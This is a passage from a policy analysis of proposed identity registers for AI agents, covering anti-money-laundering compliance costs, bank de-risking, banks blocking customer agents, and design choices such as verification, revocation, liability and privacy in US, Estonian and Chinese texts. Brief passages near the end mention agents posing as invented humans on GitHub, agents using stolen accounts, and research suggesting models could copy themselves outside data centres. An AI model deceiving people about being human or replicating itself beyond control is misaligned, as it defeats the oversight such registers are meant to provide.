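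The British figure has a similar problem. LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *True Cost of Financial Crime Compliance 2024* (2024), produced with the consultancy Oxford Economics, puts compliance spending at £38.3 billion in 2023. It multiplies median costs of £6.8 million and £130 million by 750 medium-sized and 255 large firms respectively, so the large firms account for 87% of the total. But a firm counts as large once its revenue passes £50 million, and a firm with revenue of £60 million can't be spending £130 million on compliance. Using a median could also make the total too low, if a few giant banks spend far more than the rest. The report also gives average spending of £188 million per firm, almost five times the average implied by its own total.

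Official figures are scarcer. GAO itemized the 2018 anti-money-laundering costs of 11 American banks, excluding fines and sanctions work. Direct costs ranged from about $14,000 to $21 million per bank. They averaged 0.6% of operating expenses at the three largest banks and about 2% at the three smallest.

McKinsey, which advises banks on automating this work, says banks commonly assign up to 10–15% of their staff to it. It is hard to see how that figure and GAO's 0.6% could both be true of the same bank. GAO didn't use a representative sample, and it chose banks with no recent enforcement orders, which may have needed to spend less on fixing their compliance programs. But that seems unlikely to explain a roughly twentyfold gap.

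Neither the UK nor the US government seems to know what complying with anti-money-laundering rules costs nationally. HM Treasury's *Improving the effectiveness of the Money Laundering Regulations* (2025) reports that the department's 2024 survey of compliance costs received 136 responses. *Treasury Surveys Banks on Hidden Costs of Fighting Money Laundering* reports that FinCEN was still taking comments in May 2026 on a plan to ask American firms what they spend on compliance.

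Britain has an official estimate of the savings from one small change. The Treasury wants to relax the enhanced checks that firms must run on customers linked to certain higher-risk countries. The Regulatory Policy Committee (2026), which reviews the government's impact assessments, accepted that this would save businesses £172.1 million a year. The Treasury assumed that half of the affected business would move to standard checks, which cost 56% as much as enhanced ones. If that is the whole calculation, the enhanced checks now cost about £780 million a year. The saving depends directly on the assumption that half the business would move, and the committee said the Treasury should do more to justify it.

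| Figure | What it covers | Method | Who paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $206.1 billion a year | Worldwide, 2023 | Survey of 1,181 professionals | LexisNexis, which sells compliance products |
| $61 billion a year | US and Canada, 2023 | Average from 160 of those professionals, times the number of institutions | LexisNexis |
| £38.3 billion a year | UK, 2023 | Median costs for medium and large firms, times the number of firms | LexisNexis |
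| $14,000 to $21 million per bank | 11 US banks, 2018, without sanctions work | Cost of each activity at each bank | US government |
| £172.1 million saved a year | Lighter UK checks on customers linked to some higher-risk countries | Assumes half of the business moves to standard checks | UK government |

### How much of it pays for identity

Firms spend most of this money on work other than finding out who customers are. In the British survey, identity checks on new customers made up 15.4% of costs. Monitoring customers and their transactions took 23.5%, and screening new customers against sanctions lists, lists of politicians and bad press took 8.1%. Another 11.5% went on fraud checks, which many firms would presumably run without AML rules.

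If the £38.3 billion total were right, identity checks would cost £5.9 billion a year. The previous year's survey put them at £7.6 billion, which was 22.1% of a smaller total. LexisNexis attributes the fall to automation. But in the same survey, far more firms said their identity checks had become more expensive than said they had become cheaper, so the drop may just reflect which firms answered.

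GAO's figures are easier to apply to a register of agents. The 11 banks spent an average of $15 to identify each new customer and assess the risk, ranging from $5 to $44. Staff spent about half an hour on a personal account and more than an hour on a business account, often because they had to establish who owned the company.

Checking an operator once would be fairly cheap. If a register listed people, checking someone running a thousand copies of a shopping agent would cost $15. Running a separate check for every copy would cost $15,000 and reveal nothing more about him.

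Banks spend more on monitoring transactions than on reporting the suspicious ones. One bank in GAO's sample reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018, investigated 60 and filed nine suspicious activity reports, at a cost of about $4,100 per report. Across the sample, about 7% of the cost of suspicious activity reporting went on completing and filing the reports. Most of the rest paid people to review transactions that turned out to be harmless. A marketplace that had to review every odd order from an agent could face similar costs, though software would do more of the reviewing now than it did in 2018.

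### Why a bank drops an honest customer

Compliance costs also affect who gets an account. A bank expects to lose money on a customer when the expected profit before checks is less than the cost of checking plus the expected penalty. Dropping whole groups of customers for this reason is called de-risking.

In this invented example, a small shop sends money abroad for immigrant workers, and its account earns its bank $3,000 a year. Money launderers also use such shops, so bank staff spend 40 hours a year reviewing the shop's transactions, which costs $2,000 at $50 an hour. The bank thinks there is a 1 in 500 chance that the shop is laundering money, bank staff will miss it and regulators will fine the bank $1 million, which adds an expected penalty of $2,000. The bank therefore expects to lose $1,000 a year by keeping the shop as a customer, so it closes the account, although 499 of 500 such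 shops would never have caused a fine.

The bank could charge the shop an extra $1,000 instead. But GAO found that the 11 banks it studied generally didn't try to recover compliance costs directly from customers, and limited access to higher-risk services to keep costs down.

The bank's calculation leaves out the cost to the shop's customers. Closing the account could force them to pay a more expensive competitor an extra $20,000 a year to send the same money home, while saving the bank only $1,000.

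Of 86 American banks with money transmitters as customers, 40 told GAO that they had closed at least one such account between 2014 and 2016 for reasons related to money laundering. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2019) gives two common reasons: the customer didn't provide the information the bank needed, or compliance costs made the customer unprofitable. The second reason follows from the arithmetic above. Closures for the first reason may show the rules working as intended. The figure of 40 also doesn't distinguish a bank that closed one account for good reason from a bank that closed fifty.

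In another GAO survey, an estimated 80% of banks near the Mexican border (plus or minus 11 percentage points) limited or refused accounts for customers they considered high-risk, because those customers drew more attention from regulators (regreport.info, 2018). GAO concluded in *Bank Secrecy Act* that money-laundering risk appeared to be one factor in the region's reduced access to banking. It asked FinCEN and the bank regulators to review whether their rules were making banks less willing to serve people. The bank regulators agreed, and FinCEN sent no written comments.

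Banks have also cut off other banks. A correspondent bank holds accounts for foreign banks so they can make payments in currencies such as dollars. In a 2015 World Bank survey, about half of the banking authorities and three-quarters of the large international banks reported a decline in these relationships. A small country that loses its last few correspondents has trouble paying for imports, even if its own banks followed the rules.

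How much of this the AML rules caused is disputed. In its 2021 review of its standards' unintended consequences, FATF accepted that remittance firms, charities and correspondent banks had lost services, but attributed much of the problem to countries and banks applying the standards badly. FATF wrote the standards, so it had an interest in reaching this conclusion. In its 2023 strategy on de-risking, the US Treasury named profitability as the main factor in banks' decisions, and compliance costs as one of the things that affect profitability.

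The Treasury's finding doesn't clear the rules of blame, though people sometimes quote it as if it did. The shop in the example is profitable for the bank before the cost of the checks and unprofitable after it, so low profits and AML rules both explain why it lost its account. A shop that earned the bank $50,000 a year would have kept its account under the same rules. A charity that sends a few payments a year into a war zone is in a worse position than the shop, because its balance is small and each payment may take hours to check.

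In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed letting banks direct more of their effort towards higher-risk customers and away from what it calls a "check-the-box" exercise. That should make ordinary customers cheaper to serve. It doesn't obviously help the remittance shop, which is one of the higher-risk customers. A smaller expected penalty would help. If examiners tolerated honest mistakes and the bank's expected penalty fell to $500, the account would earn the bank $500 a year again.

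### What a small developer would pay

Some costs of a register would be the same for every provider, however many users it has. The nine smaller banks in GAO's sample paid outside auditors an average of about $14,000 each to test their compliance. If certifying an agent cost as much, the cost per user would be about 0.14 cents for a provider with ten million users and $70 for a project with 200. Most of the project's users would probably leave rather than pay that.

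Identity rules don't always burden small firms more than large ones. When American banks had to start identifying the owners of business customers, a very large bank spent an estimated $3.7 million on the change and a small credit union spent less than $100. The large bank opened more than 36,000 business accounts in 2018 and the credit union opened one, so the cost per account was about the same. The cost of a simple duty can fall with the size of the business, but an audit has a minimum price even for a very small firm.

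A volunteer who publishes an open-source agent's code doesn't run it and can't say who does. Under the AI AGENT Act, everyone who runs their own copy would have to register to use it on a large platform. If 100,000 people did so and each check cost $15, the total would be $1.5 million, which the volunteer is unlikely to have. The draft avoids most of that cost by relying on self-attestation, which skips most of the checking.

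### Platforms with agents of their own

A company that runs both a marketplace and a shopping agent has a reason to obstruct competing agents. PYMNTS's *Bill to Regulate AI Agents Surfaces in US Senate*, citing The Information, says Amazon has changed its code to keep such agents out, though its chief executive has said he is open to letting them in. Some technology companies also worry that fewer human visitors will mean less advertising revenue.

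Amazon did this without any identity rule, so platforms don't need a register to exclude rivals, but a register could make exclusion easier. A platform can almost instantly refuse an agent that identifies itself with a signed credential, while an agent that imitates a person using a browser may get through. If platforms used credentials mainly to turn agents away, honest providers would have good reason to stop showing them.

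A platform could also accept only credentials from issuers it likes, or set a security standard that matches its own product. Outsiders would find this hard to distinguish from caution. The right of appeal in the AI AGENT Act is meant for such cases, but a start-up may run out of money before the FTC rules on its appeal.

### Banks that refuse every outside agent

Several large North American banks have gone further than the marketplaces. In October 2026, they said they were blocking their customers' agents entirely.

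Citigroup doesn't let outside agents log into accounts or carry out transactions, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026), which summarises Financial Times reporting. Customers can still give some outside services read-only access to their account information. Bank of America is limiting agents' access to deposits until it has worked out who is liable for a payment an agent authorises, and it wants a human to approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said that admitting "just any outside agent" would be too risky for the bank and its clients (Dunya News, *US banks blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts*, 2026). In Canada, RBC and BMO confirmed that they don't allow agents into online banking (BNN Bloomberg, *Some Canadian banks blocking personal AI agents amid security concerns*,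 2026).

So far this seems to have inconvenienced few people. Charles Schwab's chief executive, Richard Wurster, gets a daily report of the agents his brokerage has blocked. He told Dunya News's source that the number is small because people aren't yet using agents for their finances. RBC likewise spoke of a small portion of its clients.

Customers who do use agents take on a lot of risk. Some have given an agent their login and password, and a person in the banking industry said that a payment made this way can't count as unauthorised. *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026) reports that by 20 November, major US banks were warning customers that they would be on their own if an agent made a mistake or somebody hacked it.

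Lack of identification doesn't explain these bans very well, because the banks have already checked who their customers are, under rules far stricter than anything proposed for agents. They don't know whether the customer approved a particular payment, or who has to pay if not. A delegation credential could settle whether the customer approved it, but only a law or a contract can assign liability.

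Banks may have another motive for banning agents. Albu reports that US lenders have told regulators that agents could move idle deposits into products that pay more. If an agent moves a customer's $20,000 from an account that pays almost nothing to one that pays 4%, the customer gains about $800 a year and the bank loses a very cheap source of money. Giving the agent a credential would not remove that motive. The security worries are also real, as the attacks in the summer showed, and a bank with both reasons for a ban will naturally mention security first. One way to distinguish the two motives would be to see whether banks admit agents once the liability question is settled.

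### Whether a credential would open the door

Supporters of registration can reasonably reply that the banks are refusing every agent because they can't tell the safe ones from the rest, and that a credential they trusted would let them accept some agents and refuse others. One aim of the AI AGENT Act is to give registered agents a right of entry.

A credential could make the remittance shop worth keeping as a customer. Suppose an outside body that the bank trusts has already checked the shop, so the bank's own checks cost $500 a year instead of $2,000, and the expected penalty falls by half, to $1,000. The account would then earn the bank $1,500 a year, and the bank would want to keep it. A credential widens access in this way only if it lowers the gatekeeper's own costs or risks. If regulators would still fine the bank for relying on somebody else's check, the bank will repeat the check,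 and the shop will have paid for both.

Britain's experience with digital identities suggests that many firms won't accept them until there is a register of the companies that vouch for them. Many of the firms that answered the Treasury's consultation wanted to know how far they could rely on digital identities when checking customers. The Treasury found that few firms used them, out of habit and doubt that the providers were legitimate. Most respondents to the relevant question wanted the government to accredit providers or set minimum standards. Britain now has a public register of certified identity services, which face regular audits, and the Treasury has promised guidance on how banks and other firms can use them.

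British rules require extra checks on anyone who acts on a customer's behalf, and respondents to the same consultation split almost evenly on whether this requirement was clear. The Treasury answered that an employee who pays with a company card counts as the company itself, while an outside intermediary is a separate party. It didn't discuss AI, but banks will soon face the same question about agents. A bank that treated the woman's shopping agent like the employee would need no further check. If it treated the agent's provider as an intermediary, it would have to check the provider as well, which would make the agent more expensive to serve than the woman.

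### Records of what people's agents do

Identity rules can also reduce privacy. Suppose the woman's agent shows the same credential to a pharmacy, a divorce lawyer's booking page and a job site. Each would learn very little about her, but anyone who could combine the three logs would learn a lot. She can limit the tracking that websites already do by clearing her browser or using a second email address, but a credential tied to her legal name would link her visits wherever her agent showed it. Agents also visit far more sites than people do, so comparing prices for one grinder at 40 shops could leave 40 records.

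The register may hold the most revealing list. If each shop looks her up when the agent arrives, the register can log all 40 visits, including the ones where she bought nothing. A shop that checks a signature with a published key doesn't have to contact the register about her, though it may then learn too late of a revoked credential. In either case, a thief who copies a register also gets the names, as happened to users of South Korean websites in 2011.

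The authorities could also misuse a register, since most registers exist to let them look people up. By the end of 2018, ten American federal agencies had agreements to download FinCEN's whole database of bank reports to their own systems. FinCEN didn't track how often these agencies searched their copies, so it would have had difficulty noticing any misuse, though that doesn't mean there was any.

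An inspection in Estonia found that the country's financial intelligence unit had been using a government register to obtain the bank statements of people and companies without an adequate legal basis or the account holders' consent. In summer 2025 Liisa Pakosta, the minister of justice and digital affairs, suspended the unit's access. The Chancellor of Justice, who reviews whether officials respect the constitution, said that bank statements reveal a great deal about a person and that parliament should decide who may see them.

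Parliament approved new rules in October 2026, according to Daily Baltic's *Parliament approves rules for financial intelligence unit to regain bank-data access* (2026). The financial intelligence unit may request a statement only as far as a specific case requires, and only if it can't get the information another way. It must log each request and its legal basis, and the data protection authority will regularly review them.

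These limits are sensible and could apply to a register of agents with little change. Estonia's planned agent code would also let the authorities look up a person in a shared register, so its parliament will have to decide who may do so and for what reason. Because the limits on bank data came late, officials read people's bank statements without permission, and the unit that investigates money laundering then went without the data for more than a year. Finance minister Jürgen Ligi called the interruption disproportionate. At the end of October the new rules still needed the signature of President Ülle Madise, who had been Chancellor of Justice when the concerns arose.

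## Design choices that make registration a control

Estonia's limits on bank data came late, but drafters of a law on AI agents can decide in advance who may look up names, along with seven other matters. Those decisions determine whether registration is a control, which means that an operator whose agent does harm loses access, money or anonymity because of the register. Even a complete and accurate register can fail to have that effect, so drafters should also decide early what evidence would show that the register has become mere paperwork.

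### Provider, operator or each agent

Registering only providers is cheap because most are companies with business addresses and lawyers, but a shop that receives a bad order can't use the register to find out whose agent sent it. If each running copy of an agent is registered, the entries go out of date too quickly. Registering operators avoids both problems, but it costs more than registering providers and creates a list of private individuals.

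The register could list operators, while providers number the copies and privately record which operator each one belongs to. CyberScoop reported that Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would make providers link each agent to its human operator's identity, which is close to this design. But the registration clause in the U.S. Senate draft doesn't require that link. The draft does hold a provider responsible for a "pattern or practice" of violations by any of its agents, which gives the provider some reason to know its customers.

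An inspector could test the register by randomly picking fifty orders placed by agents and asking who ran each agent. If every answer names a software company, the register is only recording vendors, not who ran the agents.

### Self-declaration or verification

A self-reported registration form costs almost nothing and will identify most careless operators. Verification is meant to catch operators who would lie on the form, but some of them will get past it by having a nominee register in their place.

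A correctly verified name can also mislead. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll formed a company in Kentucky called Stripe, Inc, unrelated to the payments company Stripe. He then obtained an "extended validation" certificate, which websites could get only after a check on the company behind them. Some browsers displayed the verified company name beside his site's address. The check had worked as designed, since the company existed and he owned it. In 2019 Chrome and Firefox made these names less prominent, after Google's researchers found that people behaved much the same without them.

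A shop's software will check a credential every time, but it needs something to compare the name with. A company number or a record of past complaints would be more useful than a name that anyone can register in another state.

Verifying the person also does little good if the agent's key is easy to steal. Arne Ansper, a development manager at Cybernetica, told Estonia's public broadcaster that an agent would need strong authentication and a way to sign comparable to an ID card, according to Daily Baltic. He warned that Estonia's overall security could fall if the agent's security were weaker and users gave it broad authority. Estonia's data protection regulator has a related doubt about what an entry in the planned register could prove (ComplexDiscovery's *Kratt Nation paper puts the AI agent’s leash in the receiving system*).

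The strength of the check could therefore depend on what the agent is allowed to do. Self-declaration seems enough for an agent that compares prices, while one that can spend $10,000 should have a verified operator and a key that never leaves a secure device. The FTC could partly achieve this by recognising certifiers under the AI AGENT Act. Biometric Update notes that certification wouldn't give a provider an absolute safe harbour, so a certified provider could still be held liable.

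A rejection rate near zero is a bad sign. Either no dishonest people have applied or nobody is checking the applications. The authority can find out which by submitting false applications, as Findley and colleagues did with shell companies.

### Whether gatekeepers must refuse

The best evidence on refusal comes from email. In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced that from February 2024 they would require bulk senders to authenticate their messages. Google applies its rule to anyone who sends about 5,000 messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. These senders must list publicly the servers that may send their mail, sign each message cryptographically, and publish a policy on how recipients should handle messages that fail the checks. They must also keep spam complaints below 0.3% and let people unsubscribe from marketing messages with one click.

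The authentication methods had existed for about a decade or more, but many senders had not adopted them. Google first returned temporary errors for a small share of non-compliant messages, then began rejecting some outright in April. It later reported that Gmail users had received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, and that senders had sent 265 billion fewer of them in 2024.

So a large gatekeeper that refuses uncredentialed traffic can get honest senders to adopt a credential within months. The effect on spam is much less clear. The security company Kaspersky estimated that spam made up about 46% of the world's email in 2023 and about 47% in 2024. Spammers can authenticate too, and Cloudflare, which filters email, reported in 2023 that 89% of the unwanted messages it detected had passed at least one of the authentication checks.

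The complaint limit may matter more than the signature. A spammer can buy a domain and sign everything correctly, but once enough recipients complain, Gmail can block that domain. The signature makes this fair, because nobody else can easily send spam in the domain's name and draw complaints against it. A marketplace could likewise use a credential to identify whose record it is checking and a complaint limit to decide whether the agent stays.

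No law made Google do this. Gmail suffers when its users get spam. A shop that turns away an agent loses a sale, and the harm it prevents may be only to somebody else, so a legal duty to refuse is most useful for businesses like the shop. The AI AGENT Act contains no such duty, and CyberScoop points out that the FTC couldn't bar platforms from using providers that fall short of its standards. The FTC could only take those providers off its list.

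To avoid shutting out honest people while few agents have credentials, a law could follow Google's example by starting with warnings and then having gatekeepers refuse a growing share of requests without credentials.

Gatekeepers also need a way to check whom an agent represents and what it may do. Estonia's agent code deals with the person granting authority. A separate €1 million project is meant to work out how public services receiving an agent's request can make these checks, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait*. The project runs until April 2028, and its architecture depends on tests still to come, so Estonians could have agent codes before public services have an agreed way to check an agent's authority.

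Gatekeepers that log every credential but never reject one are only keeping records for the regulator. The authority should ask each gatekeeper how many agents it refused last month and how many of those turned out to be harmless.

### All agents or only risky acts

Requiring registration only for agents that make payments, create accounts or send bulk messages would exempt most agents and still cover much of what a fraudster needs. A rule for every agent is simple to state, but it would also apply to software that sorts a person's calendar.

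The Estonian Information System Authority distinguishes between looking up information, performing an action, and obtaining a person's approval or signature. Permission for one should not imply permission for another. The AI AGENT Act would let the FTC set special terms for particular commercial settings, considering privacy, financial security and personal safety. China's Implementation Opinions instead support mandatory standards in fields such as healthcare, transport, media and public security, according to Sinocism's translation.

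Basing registration on an agent's sector seems worse than basing it on what the agent does. An agent that books a hospital appointment is harmless, while one that opens 500 accounts on a gardening forum probably isn't.

Any threshold gives people a reason to stay just below it. Bank customers who want to avoid a currency transaction report split a large deposit into several of less than $10,000, which is itself a crime under American law. Google handles the problem more neatly by counting all messages from the same main domain together, including those from subdomains, and by permanently classifying a sender as a bulk sender once it reaches the 5,000 mark. A threshold for agents would likewise have to add up the activity of all the copies an operator runs, which is another reason to register operators.

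A rule triggered by an act should ideally apply to whoever performs it, because a rule that covers only agents misses those that pretend to be human, like the agents that invented people on GitHub. Suppose a marketplace requires a verified identity before anyone's twentieth refund claim in a day. The rule applies whether a person or their software makes the claim, and very few honest shoppers will ever have to identify themselves. Someone could still open a thousand accounts and make one claim from each, so the rule would also have to cover bulk account creation.

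A bunch of operators sitting just under the threshold would suggest that the rule is changing how people count their agents and little else.

### How fast revocation works, and who may order it

Websites have relied on revocable credentials for decades. A certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the real site, and if a thief steals the site's private key, the issuer is supposed to revoke the certificate. In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a software flaw that let attackers read private keys from servers. A study found that three weeks later, more than 87% of the certificates that needed revoking had not been revoked.

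Revocation often wouldn't have helped anyway. A 2015 study found that no desktop browser fully checked for revoked certificates in its default settings and that no mobile browser checked at all. Checking slowed pages down. Browsers that did check usually accepted the certificate if the issuer's server didn't respond, since otherwise a fault at one issuer would have taken down every site that used its certificates. Adam Langley, who then worked on Chrome's security at Google, compared this kind of check to a seat belt that snaps in a crash, because an attacker who controls the connection can block the server's response.

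The industry now relies more on expiry, which works without anyone looking anything up. The maximum lifetime of a new certificate fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and will fall to 47 in March 2029. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates, offers some that last about six days.

Even six days is a long time for an agent. The harm it does before it stops depends on how long people take to notice the problem, decide what to do, and get that decision to every shop. Suppose the woman's faulty agent orders a $74 grinder from a different shop every three minutes until it has tried 200. A shop notices after an hour, and the provider takes another hour to decide. If the credential stays valid for 24 hours after that, all 200 orders go through, costing $14,800. If it lasts one hour, at most 60 go through, costing $4,440.

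Very short-lived credentials make an outage at the issuer more harmful. A two-hour outage would lock out every honest agent that depends on one-hour credentials from that issuer. A limit on claims would work better against the four-minute refund scam than any revocation procedure.

Deciding who may revoke a registration is partly a question of fairness. In July 2024 the certificate company DigiCert found that it had not properly checked who controlled the domains behind about 83,000 certificates. Industry rules gave it 24 hours to revoke them. Alegeus, which runs health benefit accounts, won a temporary court order blocking the revocation of its certificates, and DigiCert then gave other customers in exceptional circumstances a few extra days. Nobody seems to have misused the certificates, so the delay probably did no harm, but a large customer with a lawyer will ask for the same delay even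 when waiting is dangerous.

Different parties should therefore have different powers. The user should be able to withdraw her own permission at any moment, as the AI AGENT Act already provides, and a shop should be able to refuse to deal with an agent. A provider could suspend an agent everywhere while it investigates. Only the authority should be able to ban an operator from every service, and an emergency ban should lapse after a few days unless an independent reviewer confirms it.

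The simplest check is for the authority to revoke a test credential without warning and count the services that still accept it an hour later.

### Money behind the name

A victim who finds the operator may still get nothing. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) advises companies to cover security, logging, incident notification and liability in their contracts with agent suppliers. Someone shopping for a grinder can't negotiate such a contract. In June the Estonian prime minister said it must be clear "who is ultimately responsible" for an agent's actions (ERR News, *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents*, 2026). But DigiconAsia listed liability among the questions left open by Estonia's plan to issue the codes.

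The cheapest option is a clear rule on who pays when an agent causes harm. Blycha and colleagues argue that an operator can't escape liability by claiming that an agent is unpredictable, since unpredictable behaviour is a foreseeable risk. They also warn that strict liability, which applies without fault, would discourage people from using agents unless operators had a practical way to manage their exposure, such as insurance.

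**Insurance.** Compulsory insurance would let victims claim from a solvent insurer, which may charge careless operators more or refuse to cover them. But nearly every American state requires car insurance, and the Insurance Research Council estimated that about one in seven drivers was still uninsured in 2022. Insurance can also make people less careful. The economists Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia studied American states from 1970 to 1998 and concluded that wider car insurance led to more traffic deaths, presumably because insured drivers had less to lose. Making operators pay part of each loss themselves, known as an excess, would preserve some of their incentive to be careful.

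Liability policies also usually exclude harm the insured person causes on purpose, so insurance helps the victims of the runaway grinder agent more than those of the refund scam. In Britain, motor insurers partly fill a similar gap by funding a body that compensates people hit by uninsured or untraced drivers.

A drafter can't assume that insurers will sell the cover, either. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that insurers including AIG and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies. Insurers dislike facing many losses at once, and one faulty update could make thousands of agents fail on the same day.

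**Bonds and deposits.** American freight brokers, who match shippers with trucking companies, must post a bond so that truckers can recover money a broker owes them. In October 2013 the required bond rose from $10,000 to $75,000, and thousands of brokers lost their registration. It is unclear from the numbers alone how many of them were dishonest and how many were just small. Since then, cargo thieves have regularly posed as registered brokers and trucking companies, and the bond makes a stolen broker identity look more trustworthy.

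If every operator posted the same bond, it would be too large for a hobbyist and too small for someone running a swarm of agents. The deposit could instead rise with the amount an operator's agents can take before anyone checks their claims. If the man deposits $1,000, shops would accept no more than $1,000 of refund claims from him until they had confirmed the earlier ones. He could make 13 claims of $74, but to make a thousand at once he would have to deposit $74,000 and then forfeit it. Shops would need to share a running total of his claims, and the deposit would do nothing about a break-in, where the damage has no natural limit.

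The risk to watch for with a bond is that nobody ever claims the money. Most companies that supply medical equipment under Medicare, the American health programme for older people, have had to post a $50,000 bond since 2009. Suppliers had paid for these bonds, but in 2013 the health department's inspector general called them an unused tool for recovering overpayments.

### Who holds the names

An open register lets victims find an agent's operator without asking permission and lets journalists find errors, but it also lets a stalker find out which agents a woman uses. Open registration seems acceptable for companies, which already publish their directors' names, but hard to justify for individuals.

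If an authority holds operators' names, it matters a lot who may ask for them. Anyone can see a British number plate, but the licensing agency holds the keeper's name. Private parking companies can buy a keeper's details for £2.50, and did so more than 14 million times in the year to March 2025. A rule that lets anyone with "reasonable cause" look up an agent's operator could easily lead to a similar trade in operators' details.

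A private issuer, such as the woman's bank, could keep her name and disclose it only under a legal order. There would be no central list to steal. The issuer could also give each shop a different code for her, so the 40 shops that saw her agent couldn't combine their records. A shop could still send a complaint to the issuer, which could cancel all her codes. The weakness is delay, especially if the issuer is abroad or bankrupt, so the law would have to set a deadline for disclosure and specify who inherits the records.

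The technical design can undo this protection. In August 2025 Let's Encrypt shut down the service that browsers used to check whether one of its certificates was still valid, partly because each check revealed to Let's Encrypt which website someone was visiting. It now publishes lists of revoked certificates instead, and an issuer of agent credentials could do the same.

A log of every request for a name, with the reason and the time taken to answer, would show how well the arrangement is working. If victims wait longer on average for a name than the provider keeps its records, the register isn't helping them.

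### Foreign registrations

An agent can shop in thirty countries in one afternoon. Requiring its operator to register in all thirty would favour large companies, but accepting registration from any country would lead dishonest operators to register wherever checks are weakest.

The European Union takes a middle course on people's electronic identities. Since 2018, public services have had to accept approved identity schemes from other member states if those schemes meet the level of assurance the service requires. Public digital services must also accept the EU's new identity wallets from the end of 2026, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*. The wallet could give an agent's operator a verified identity across the EU without a separate register in every country, although it wouldn't show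 what the agent is allowed to do.

Browser makers recognise certificate issuers from around the world and drop those that break the rules. In June 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, which now markets "know your agent" checks, after a series of compliance failures. Existing certificates kept working, so honest websites had time to change supplier.

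For agents, the conditions for recognition should include how quickly the foreign register acts on complaints. An entry is of little use if the foreign authority verifies passports carefully but never revokes a registration. Countries could also require foreign operators to name a local representative who can receive court papers. But if one office represents 4,000 operators and can't reach any of them, the requirement recreates the problem of nominee directors.

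### The agents that stay outside

The most serious objection is that criminals won't register, and that someone running an open-weight model on their own computer has no provider to make them register. The eight choices would then mainly burden people who were never going to do much harm.

Supporters reply that a criminal's agent still has to deal with ordinary businesses. It may need a server to run on, an account to post from and a bank to receive the money, and the companies that provide these can require identification even if the agent's maker can't. This seems right for fraud at scale, since the refund scammer can run his copies anywhere but still needs accounts at the shops and a way to receive $74,000.

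The reply is weaker for hosting. Some hosting companies make a business of ignoring complaints about their customers, and in February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned one of them, the Russian firm Zservers, for supporting ransomware gangs. Agents may also become less dependent on hosts. Blycha and colleagues cite Anthropic research from October 2026 suggesting that AI models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre.

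Registration is weakest against break-ins. An agent attacking a network doesn't ask for service, and it may use a stolen account on a respectable platform, as OpenAI's agents did. Stronger passwords and faster software fixes would help more than any register.

So the objection narrows the acts worth covering, but it doesn't defeat registration. For each act, a drafter should ask whether the criminal needs a gatekeeper's consent, whether the gatekeeper can tell a real credential from a stolen one, and whether the criminal can go elsewhere. Cashing out through a bank does reasonably well on these questions, but posting an insult does badly on the last because the poster can easily use another site.

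### How the American, Estonian and Chinese texts score

Below, "strong" means the text would give somebody real power over a harmful agent, "partial" means an important piece is missing, "weak" means an operator could easily ignore or avoid the provision, and "open" means the decision is left to later rules. The American column uses the June draft of the AI AGENT Act, and the Estonian column uses the plan as Estonia's government described it between June and November.

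| Choice | AI AGENT Act | Estonia's agent code | China's Implementation Opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to register | Partial: lists providers, who answer for repeated violations, but not their customers | Partial: leads to a person, but leaves out companies at first | Open: officials may explore a platform |
| Verification | Weak: allows self-attestation, with up to 180 days for evaluation | Partial: the state knows the person, but the security of the agent's own login is in dispute | Open: plans standards for trustworthy certification |
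| Refusal by gatekeepers | Weak: platforms may refuse | Weak: no duty on shops or banks announced in June | Open: depends on sector rules |
| Which acts | Partial: covers dealings with large platforms, and the FTC can add terms for risky settings | Weak: voluntary for any act | Partial: supports mandatory standards in several sensitive sectors |
| Revocation | Partial: real-time standards planned, but the FTC can deregister only for breaches of duties to users | Open: a separate project has adopted revocable authority as a principle | Open: encourages tools that can block misbehaving agents |
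| Money to pay victims | Weak: large fines, but no rule on who bears the loss | Open: liability unsettled in June | Open: depends on other laws |
| Who holds the names | Partial: users' names can stay with providers | Partial: authorities can look people up in a shared register | Open: a platform might manage agents' identities |
| Foreign registrations | Open: the registration clause makes no distinction | Open: starts from Estonian identity, though EU wallets could extend it | Open: encourages work on international standards |

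The entries in the Chinese column would change if officials made the plans binding. Geopolitechs interprets the document as a plan for a future internet in which agents deal directly with one another. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) reports that Chinese standard setters have published draft safety requirements for how agents interact with one another and with outside tools, and have approved a project to write a mandatory national standard. Whether that standard requires services to refuse unregistered agents will matter more than whether the platform opens.

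Estonia has the best starting point but has also rushed the most. Delovye Vedomosti reported that officials and others had 12 days to comment on the bill. Cybernetica called the draft incomplete and contradictory and advised ministries not to approve it as written. According to Daily Baltic, no ministry had approved it by the deadline, though the cabinet approved it in November. The most useful amendment would require a signature as strong as an Estonian ID card's before an agent does anything that binds its owner.

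Changing "may" to "shall" in the American bill would require platforms to refuse unregistered agents. By itself that could backfire, because operators would have more reason to avoid the official channel and use agents that control a browser, which the bill doesn't cover. It would be safer to require a verified identity for a few acts, such as bulk account creation, however the customer connects to the platform.

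## Estimating the benefit and measuring it afterwards

Changing "may" to "shall" in the AI AGENT Act could easily matter more than how carefully the FTC verifies providers. A small model gives a rough idea of the difference. Every input below is invented, because nobody has the data to fill in such a model properly, but the model still shows which guesses the answer depends on.

### A model with four inputs

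For each kind of harm, the share that an identity rule prevents is

p = b[(1 − e)(1 − d) + e·t]

- b is the share of harmful acts that meet a gatekeeper who must check for a credential.
- e is the share of those acts that come with a credential that passes.
- d is the share of blocked harm that happens somewhere else instead.
- t is the share of harm under a passing credential that revocation, or the fear of being traced, averts.

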